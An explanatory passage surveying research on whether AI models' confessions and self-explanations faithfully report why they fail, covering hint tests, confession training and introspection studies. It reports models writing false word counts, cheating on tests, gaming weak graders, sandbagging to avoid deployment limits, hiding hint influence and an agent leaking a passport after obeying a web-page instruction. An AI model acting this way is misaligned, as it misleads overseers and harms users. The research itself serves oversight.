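Developers can also train a model to report honestly whether it did what it was asked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty, and this grade does not affect the reward for the main answer.

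In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so the model earns more by cheating. If it then denies cheating in its confession, it might fool the grader half the time. But if it admits cheating, it can point to the line where it did so, which is easy to check, so an admission might earn the reward 90% of the time (an invented figure). The model therefore does best by cheating and admitting it, which is why the method exposes bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

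An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports the argument. The grader was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it in its main answers. The same grader marked the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI also tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it disobeyed its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, that is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations it failed to confess to therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, that share would be 11%, but if it misbehaved in only 10%, it would be 44%.

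In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because it rarely confessed to things it hadn't done even before training. When it had behaved badly, it was much more likely after training to say that it had broken an instruction, whereas before training it had more often said that it was unsure.

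*Self-report fine-tuning*, the method in *Spilling the Beans* (2025), uses a simpler question. In its training conversations, the model is asked a factual question it can answer correctly, gives either a true or a false answer, and then has to say honestly which it gave. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes this training as generalising to admissions of hidden goals. Its own method trains an honest persona in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model works, so the training cannot alter the model's ordinary behaviour.

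Without training aimed at honesty, whether a model admits failure can depend on luck. Feng and colleagues trained the same small model 20 times on the number puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered only the rounding, could produce a large difference. Larger models also varied widely, although the share of puzzles they solved varied more than the small model's did.

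A company that counts its agent's admissions can therefore be misled when it changes models. If both versions fail 1,000 times a month, but the old one admits 90% of its failures and the new one 26%, the count will drop from 900 to 260 although nothing has improved. Training that specifies when to report should help. When Feng and colleagues trained a model to begin with a polite phrase after one marker and omit it after another, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 training runs. Without such a rule, use of the phrase ranged from 0% to 90%. To compare versions fairly, a company would still need to measure how often each one admits independently confirmed failures.

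### Admitting what happened and explaining why

The case for honest confessions depends on confessions being easy to check, and a motive is much harder to check than an act. A grader can tell that a sentence has the wrong number of words, but not why the model wrote a false count beside it, unless the reasoning text happens to contain the reason. If a plausible motive gets the same grade as the true one, training could make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

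Self-report fine-tuning has a similar gap. A model can learn to report that its answer was false by comparing the answer with its stored knowledge, without any information about why it gave that answer.

The confession follow-up included a test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. Its confessions seemed to get worse with training, but when Barak and colleagues read them, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit. A cause record based on such a confession would include the event but not its cause.

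Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a model used to detect properties of another model's behaviour. Many of the tests were about causes, since the monitor had to judge whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some. The confession form covers broken instructions, so it has no obvious place for an influence that broke none, while the chain of thought can reveal something that nobody knew to ask about.

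A confession also doesn't settle whether the agent made a mistake or knowingly broke an instruction. The form makes the model go back over each instruction, and it may only then notice a breach that it had missed during the task. In the letter example, the model's reasoning text is better evidence of what it knew, because there it wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. OpenAI found that when models failed to confess a breach, the cause was nearly always real confusion, so a confession that reports no breach does little to rule out a mistake.

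Developers may nevertheless have to rely more on confessions. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting what the model was doing. OpenAI found that confessions work even when a model writes no chain of thought. A confession might still reveal that a model like Astra had broken a rule, but investigators would learn less from its reasoning, which is one of their best sources of guesses about why.

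## How is the truth of a self-explanation tested, and what have the tests found?

To check whether a self-explanation is faithful, an investigator must compare it with whatever actually produced the behaviour. Usually nobody knows what that was, which is why the explanation is needed. Lindsey and colleagues could look inside a small model and see that it had not carried the 1 when adding, but an agent's run is far more complicated than addition.

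Researchers therefore measure something that should correlate with faithfulness. They can plant a cause of the model's behaviour and see whether the model mentions it, or check whether the model's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour. A model could do well on both tests and still give a false explanation of a particular failure.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. A researcher asks the question again, but adds a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, because the rest of the prompt is the same and C is wrong. The researcher then reads the chain of thought. The model passes if it mentions relying on the professor, and fails if it gives only chemical arguments for C. If the model sticks to B, the researcher doesn't count the case, because the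 hint had no visible influence.

This test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased models towards certain answers, for example by attributing an answer to an expert, and found that the models often followed the bias without mentioning it.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. That result is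 probably the most relevant to real failures, because an agent that has learned to cheat in training is in a similar position.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six types of hint, including a supposed earlier answer by the model itself and an answer key obtained without permission. Five of the types added text to the prompt, and with these the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young scored the chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models judged the cases where it found none. The table shows six of the 12 models.

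| Model | Passed, according to Claude | Passed, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The results depend heavily on whether Claude or a word search does the scoring. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. For hints from a professor, the pass rate across all models was 54% when scored by Claude and 97% when scored by the word search. The word search passes any chain of thought that mentions the professor, even if the model then argues for the answer as though the professor had not influenced its choice.

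DeepSeek-R1 also passed almost twice as often as in the earlier study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A pass rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so quoting it as the share of a model's explanations that are true would be a mistake.

The type of hint has a similar effect. According to Claude, models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79% of cases, but a hint presented as their own earlier answer in only 36%. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may have learned to comment on things that look improper and to use ordinary help without mentioning it. If so, an investigator reading an agent's explanations can expect to find the suspicious influences but miss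 many of the ordinary ones, such as an ambiguous file name.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough word count, models mentioned the hint in about 88% of chains of thought but only 29% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, investigators should not treat an agent's closing message as a substitute for its chain of thought.

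### Hints in the places where agents look

A hint in the user's message is easy to notice, but agents also get information from emails, files and web pages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of a hint affects the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought, using 15 open-weight models, several of them released in 2026. In one scenario, the model is asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and sees evidence of which side the user would favour. The evidence appears in the same wording either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

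Gema and colleagues use a stricter standard than most hint tests, because the model must state in its chain of thought that it is adapting its answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool than from the user, and less often when it was raw material than when it was a summary. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Poor comprehension doesn't explain these differences well, because the 11 models they tested for it all identified the favoured side from the evidence more than 80% of the time.

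Some models rarely follow the evidence, so they can have few hidden influences even when their admission rate is low. Suppose one model adapts its answer to the evidence in 10 out of 100 cases and admits it in two, while another adapts in 60 and admits it in 30. The second model has the higher admission rate, 50% against 20%, but it has 30 hidden cases instead of eight. Gema and colleagues therefore also report hidden cases as a share of all cases. This share was also higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

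This is the most important result from hint tests so far for failure analysis. In the example of the deleted monitoring code, the performance report that listed the module as slow came from a tool. A coder who looks for triggers only in the chain of thought is more likely to miss one in a tool result than one in the user's instructions, so it makes sense to read the tool results separately. But Gema and colleagues tested only preferences, and models may report other kinds of influence differently.

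Some of the hidden cases may also be coincidences. Gema and colleagues tested evidence for both sides of every question, so a model that always took the same side would match the evidence half the time without being influenced by it. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched, and the rate was lowest for raw material from tools. The researchers counted only questions on which the model did not take a side when it had no evidence about the user, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model does nothing wrong by leaving out a preference that made no difference, and such cases would make the reasoning look worse where the evidence had the least effect.

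Asking for better explanations did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. The difference between how well the models admitted the influence of user messages and of tools then shrank in seven models and grew in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it shrank mostly because they became worse at admitting the influence of user messages.

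The researchers also measured how much the chain of thought helps an observer who suspects nothing in particular. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rate how far each answer was adapted to a preference. It rated an adapted answer above an unadapted one a little over 70% of the time. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer raised this figure by one or two percentage points when the preference came from the user, but brought no detectable improvement when the preference came from a tool.

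### What a missing hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model that leaves out the hint may still have accurately described other things that influenced it. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so every explanation omits something.

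In their own hint test, three small models failed in at least 80% of cases. The researchers then examined the failures with other methods. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. In another, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

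These results are consistent with those of the hint test. They show that the reasoning affected the answer, while the hint test checks whether the reasoning mentions what affected it. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for C, which then lead it to answer C. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that hints work partly in this way, through reasoning that never mentions them. An engineer who reads such a chain of thought sees part of the cause of the answer, but doesn't learn about the professor's opinion.

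They also generated many chains of thought for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, one model reached nearly 90% for hints from a professor. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the explanations were often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts would still have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87^16), and the log of a failure contains only one chain of thought. The result supports rerunning the agent several times and reading all the explanations, though this would help only with some influences. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or when black squares marked the suggested answer.

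For someone filling in a cause record, the distinction between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one matters less than it does in theory. The record is still useful if the explanation leaves out a minor influence, but if it leaves out the decisive one, the engineer will repair the wrong thing, even if every sentence in the explanation is true.

Better scoring would not remove the hint test's other limits. The test usually covers one simple behaviour, a changed answer to a question, and only one cause, which the researcher already knows. It therefore can't show whether a model would mention a cause that nobody thought to plant. It also checks only for omissions, so a model that mentions the professor along with five invented reasons passes, although an engineer would have to investigate all six. Kimi K2.5, which tends to endorse many motives at once, would do well on such a test.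 If developers train models to pass it, the models may learn to comment on hints without becoming more open about anything else.

The test may also have few cases left to examine. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that the best models are no longer swayed by such hints, so there is little influence for them to admit. They report that Claude Opus 4 was already starting to ignore the hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the measurement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic said at the time that it had no viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning was faithful.

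That is a problem for hints towards a wrong answer, because a more capable model is more likely to find the right one. It is less of a problem for questions without a right answer. The user's preferences seem to have influenced even the large 2026 models in Gema and colleagues' study, and their output often mentioned this influence. The best closed models may be harder to influence, but the study did not include any.

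### Can an observer predict the model better?

Researchers can measure how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs, rather than look for what the explanation omits. This measure is called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. An observer who believes this will expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient. The explanation has helped the observer if the model's answer does change, and misled them if it doesn't.

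Mayne and colleagues trace the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). Hase and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to large language models but measured only predictions made with the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Their 7,000 pairs of questions come from seven datasets, on topics such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Every question has two possible answers. The test has four steps:

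1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and an altered version of the question. It predicts how the first model will answer the altered version.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the altered question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

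The altered version usually describes another real person in the same dataset who differs in one or two features. This avoids odd combinations of features that a researcher or a language model might invent, such as a medically inconsistent patient. Five models made the predictions, and the researchers averaged their results.

Explanations from all 18 models made the predictions more accurate on average. The improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is hard to interpret alone, because a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

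normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, errors fall from 30 to 21 per 100 predictions, so the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 14 errors and caused 5 new ones. A normalised gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative one would mean that the explanations caused more errors than they corrected.

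The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Qwen 3 4B both improved predictions by 7.4 points, but Claude was easier to predict without explanations, so its normalised gain was higher, at 28% compared with Qwen's 24%.

This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models behave. The results held when Mayne and colleagues changed the predictors or the wording of the prompts, and when they used chains of thought from the Qwen models instead of explanations written for users. But an explanation can improve predictions in several ways, and only some of them involve naming the true cause.

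Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, depending on the predictor, and in 12% to 20% with one. An explanation can reduce this error by making the model sound settled in its opinion, whether or not it gives the right reasons. The two strongest predictors, which made this error least, also gained least from the explanations. Their normalised gains work out at about 23%, against 33% to 36% for the other three.

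Explanations written by other models were nearly as helpful. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the normalised gain was 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sensible reasoning about the question, which another model can supply without any information about how the first model produced its answer.

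The tasks are also much simpler than an agent's work. Each patient is described by a short list of features, which a researcher can change one or two at a time, and the model can give only two answers. An agent that deletes a file has read thousands of lines of text and could have done many other things. Mayne and colleagues also tried the approach on one dataset of ordinary text questions, but they say extending it to free-form output is still an open problem.

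### Do larger models explain themselves better?

One might hope that explanations will become more faithful as models become more capable. The normalised gains give only limited support for this:

| Family | Normalised gain, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (six models) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 (four models) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
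| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Qwen's explanations improved steadily with model size, but Gemma's stopped improving after the second-smallest model, and the Claude and Gemini families showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. Among the earlier studies they cite, one found that larger models do better, another found that they do worse, and a third found mixed results.

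Hint tests don't show a clear benefit from model size either. Among Young's 12 models, the number of parameters a model uses at a time accounted for only about 7% of the variation in pass rates. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B are the same size, but one passed 81% of the time and the other 56%. Young attributes such differences mainly to training, which is plausible, but the companies that made these models also differ in many other ways.

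Longer reasoning seems to improve some models' self-explanations but not others'. In Gema and colleagues' study, the two GPT-OSS models left fewer influences unmentioned when they reasoned for longer, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not noticeably improve. In Mayne and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations became slightly more useful with more reasoning, while GPT-5.2's did not. A company would therefore have to test both its current model and its next one to learn whether the next one explains failures more truthfully.

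### Informative on average, wrong in a given case

Self-explanations do poorly on hint tests and fairly well on prediction tests, but the results are compatible. A model's decision usually depends on several things. An explanation that names most of them will help an observer predict the model's answers to most altered inputs, even if it leaves out one influence. The omission shows only when that influence changes, which may be rare in a random set of questions. A hint test checks only whether the explanation mentions one influence, the hint, in cases the researcher selected because the hint decided the answer.

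GPT-5.2 is an example of both. Its explanations had a normalised gain of 35%, among the best of the 18 models. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained, without mentioning gender, that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone relying on that principle would have expected it to continue again when the researchers swapped the men and the women, but it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

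Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models they examined and up to 15% for the smallest. Averaged over all models, the normalised gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, meaning predictors would have done better without its explanations.

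The average rate probably does not apply to the failures a company investigates. An agent fails more often when something unexpected influences it. If models tend to leave such influences out, their explanations will be worse for failures than for ordinary decisions. The models in these tests also had no obvious reason to misreport anything. Mayne and colleagues say an important unanswered question is how such cases relate to ones where a model may try to hide its reasoning.

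### Random answers and useful explanations

Some researchers doubt that such tests can measure faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that most of them rest on assumptions that do not hold for language models. One is that a model behaves consistently, but the same prompt can produce a different answer and explanation each time. Another is that similar inputs lead to similar decisions unless the reasoning differs, but removing a comma can change a model's answer. The tests also often assume that each part of the input contributes separately, but a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, some models still label a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion.

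The first two objections do affect the hint test. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, so some answers may have changed just because of the extra text. Hinting at the model's supposed earlier answer changed the result in 650 of 5,976 runs, or 11%. Suppose any added sentence would change the answer in 6% of runs, and a third of those changes would land on the hinted option by chance. Then about 120 of the 650 cases would have nothing to do with the hint's content, and the rate at which models admitted the hint's influence would be about 43% instead of 36%. The 6% is invented, but researchers could measure the real figure by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

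Random variation in the models' answers puts a score of 100% on the prediction test out of reach, but it doesn't explain why the explanations score as low as they do. Mayne and colleagues had two of the models answer the altered questions many times, and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the most likely answer. The normalised gain would be 78% for one model and 91% for the other. Their actual gains were 36% and 35%.

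The third objection is harder to answer because it applies to causes in general, not just these tests. One influence can mask another, as in Aditya and Gerson's email experiment, so a true explanation may look false if a researcher changes only the influence it names. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by changing up to two features at once. Someone investigating a real failure can also change several suspected causes together before concluding that none of them mattered.

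Herrewijnen and colleagues propose paying more attention to what people can do with an explanation. A self-explanation can put a technical analysis into plain language, or set out arguments for someone making a decision. A doctor who reads a model's arguments for and against a diagnosis can check them against the patient's symptoms and test results. If the arguments are good, it hardly matters whether they led the model to its conclusion.

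Failure analysis is different because the engineer wants to know about the model. Suppose the agent that leaked the passport explains that it thought hotels require a scan for every booking. This explanation would score well on most measures of usefulness, because it is clear and suggests an easy repair, which is to add an instruction that bookings don't require identity documents. But if the agent sent the scan because it obeys any instruction it finds on a web page, the company will have closed the case without fixing the fault, and the agent could send a bank statement the next time a page contains an instruction to do so. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that unfaithful explanations can obscure how a model fails, and therefore treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities that both need testing.

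Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they want explanations to be useful as well as faithful. Their proposal is a reasonable way to choose among explanations that someone has already checked, but an engineer still has to make sure that check is done.

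## Do models know things about their own causes that outsiders cannot learn?

A model's explanation of its own failure would deserve extra trust if the model had what researchers call privileged access. This means information a model has about itself that another model cannot match, even after training on the same data about the first model's behaviour. A model without privileged access may still explain its failures well, but only in the way any good reader of the log could. Its explanation then deserves no more weight in a cause record than one from an equally good outside coder.

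Whether a model has privileged access matters most when the log fits two explanations. For example, the agent that sent the passport scan to a stranger may have recognised that the user would object, yet left no trace of this in its chain of thought. An outside reader can only guess. If the model has privileged access, it could in principle report what it recognised, and its answer would be new evidence. Otherwise its answer is another interpretation of the same log, and an engineer who treats it as independent support counts the same evidence twice.

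### Predicting one's own answers

The usual test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trains model A on examples of A's behaviour and model B on the same kind and number of examples of A's behaviour. If A predicts A's behaviour on new questions better than B does, A is probably using something that the examples don't contain.

The researchers might show a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and ask what the second character of its continuation would be. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked for a property of the continuation because a model could produce the continuation itself by ignoring the question and completing the sentence. They also didn't allow chain of thought, because the model could have written "Fuji" first and then read off the letter.

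After training, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time on datasets it had not trained on. GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time. To check whether Llama was simply better at the task, the researchers swapped the roles, and GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did (49.4% to 36.6%). GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

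*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model's apparent advantage in predicting itself could come from differences between the two models, such as their training data, rather than from introspection. Swapping the models' roles rules out the simplest version of this objection, that one model is better at predicting everything. It doesn't show that only Llama can predict Llama this accurately, because a third model with very similar training might do equally well.

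Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by internally working out the continuation and then taking its second letter. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character's name in a story. Such outputs are probably too long to work out internally before answering, and an agent's run is far longer. Even if self-simulation worked for an agent, it would only tell the agent what it would do, which an engineer can find out more reliably by running it.

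The advantage disappeared in the experiment closest to failure analysis, in which models predicted whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would influence an answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so both models had learned something about when these prompts influence Llama.

### An advantage with hints

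Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find that Qwen3-8B could learn to predict how hints affected its own answers better than another model could. They recorded Qwen's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a final line such as "Hint: A". Then they trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to say whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Without the training, Qwen got both right 9% of the time.

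The advantage was smaller when the models had to predict the effect of a change inside Qwen. Suppose Qwen is completing "Paris is the capital of", and a researcher replaces part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". Qwen may now answer "Italy" or still answer "France", depending on which part the researcher replaced. Qwen correctly predicted the outcome of such swaps 64% of the time, and Llama 54%.

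In a third task, models described what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 describing its own patterns, while the older Llama-3-8B scored 77 and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers converted the smaller model's activity into a form it could use. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its internal activity resembles the target's.

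If so, a close relative of a model may be able to explain it about as well as the model can explain itself, at least on this task. That would help a company that has retired the model that failed but still has its predecessor. It also means that the advantage comes partly from compatibility. In this task, the explainer received the target's internal activity directly, and a model built along the same lines can read that activity more easily. The hint task involved only text, so this kind of compatibility can't explain Qwen's lead there.

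### The same two models, the opposite result

Hint tests cover only one planted influence, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a much wider range of behaviour, using the same two models as Li and colleagues. The data came from CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and reruns the model on edited prompts to find out why it occurs. A typical question is whether renaming two parameters in a piece of code would stop the model from describing the code wrongly.

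One copy each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and a second copy of each was trained in the same way on Llama's. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. None of the four trained copies clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the transcripts.

| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model | Reported by |
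|---|---|---|---|
| Simple properties of Llama 3.1 70B's output | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | Binder and colleagues |
| Simple properties of GPT-4o's output | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | Binder and colleagues |
| Whether hints or follow-ups influence Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) | Binder and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B's answer after removal of a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Li and colleagues |
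| Qwen3-8B's answer after a change to its internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Li and colleagues |
| Effect of varied prompt edits on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | No advantage | Matches self-prediction | Karvonen and colleagues |

Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had not found it with hints either. They also suggest that a model may have to learn the target's general habits before inside information can help. Those habits are quick to learn when the only question is whether a hint matters, but the behaviour in CHIVE is so varied that both models may still have been learning them when training ended.

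Self-simulation could also account for the difference. In Li and colleagues' hint test, Qwen could do well by working out how it would answer without the hint, because the answer is a single letter. Llama would have to guess Qwen's letter. The behaviour in CHIVE usually appears in long replies, which Qwen probably can't work out internally. Both results could then be right, and Qwen would have an advantage only when its output is short. But this doesn't explain Binder and colleagues' own result with hints, so it is at best a partial explanation. Researchers could test it by running CHIVE on questions with one-word answers.

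The CHIVE result is the more relevant one for cause records because the behaviours it covers arose by themselves and had many different causes. But it comes from two small models, and larger ones may differ. In Binder and colleagues' study, the weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of less than one percentage point. Until someone finds an advantage on varied failures, it makes sense to treat a model's account of its own failure like a competent outsider's.

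### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, and the explanations in the training data then no longer quite match the model. Developers also keep updating their models for other reasons, so facts that a model had only memorised about itself would soon be out of date.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations can track changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that all described its earlier behaviour, and penalised it for changing that behaviour, but it still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

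The effect persisted when the explanations came from another model. After training on Llama's correct explanations, which matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Binder and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-4o. After they trained it to imitate some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, it correctly predicted its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22% of the time.

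To look for a mechanism, Guo and colleagues also swapped internal activity between pairs of prompts at many points and measured how much each swap shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts were strongly correlated (0.89, where 1 is the maximum), which suggests the model uses much of the same processing to answer and to explain its answer. In a model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and that model described its old behaviour better than its current behaviour.

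They call this a different and potentially stronger version of privileged access. It is good evidence that the explanations depended on the model's current behaviour rather than just copying the training data. But each model was trained and tested on a single task with one known influence, such as a hint, so the finding doesn't settle the conflict over varied behaviour. Developers might still save money by reusing one set of training explanations after each update.

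### What training achieves without special access

Training can make self-explanations more accurate even if it gives the model no knowledge that an outsider lacks. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. Both improved on new cases from CHIVE, roughly to the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on hints, which the training did not target.

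The two models still made very different errors with hints. Before training, the small model nearly always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. When the hint was a user's opinion about a moral question, the trained version predicted this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The large model rarely answered yes, even after training. With hints on multiple-choice questions, it answered yes in 45% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 1% of those where it hadn't. In a sample with equal numbers of both, 98% of its yeses would be right but 36% of its noes would be wrong, so an engineer could rely on its "yes" much more than on its "no".

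Yes-or-no answers are of limited use, because someone has to think of the edit first and could then test it directly. An open explanation could name a cause that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two models to write such explanations, using the causes that CHIVE had found. They then asked the models to explain answers that agreed with a hint. They counted an explanation as correct if it named the hint as a cause when the hint had affected the answer, or didn't name it when the hint had no effect.

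The large model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.64 that Opus 4.8 scored as an outside reader. The small model's accuracy did not improve. Before training, it almost never said that the user's opinion had influenced its moral judgements. Afterwards, it said so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't, so counting only admissions would have made the model seem much more honest than before.

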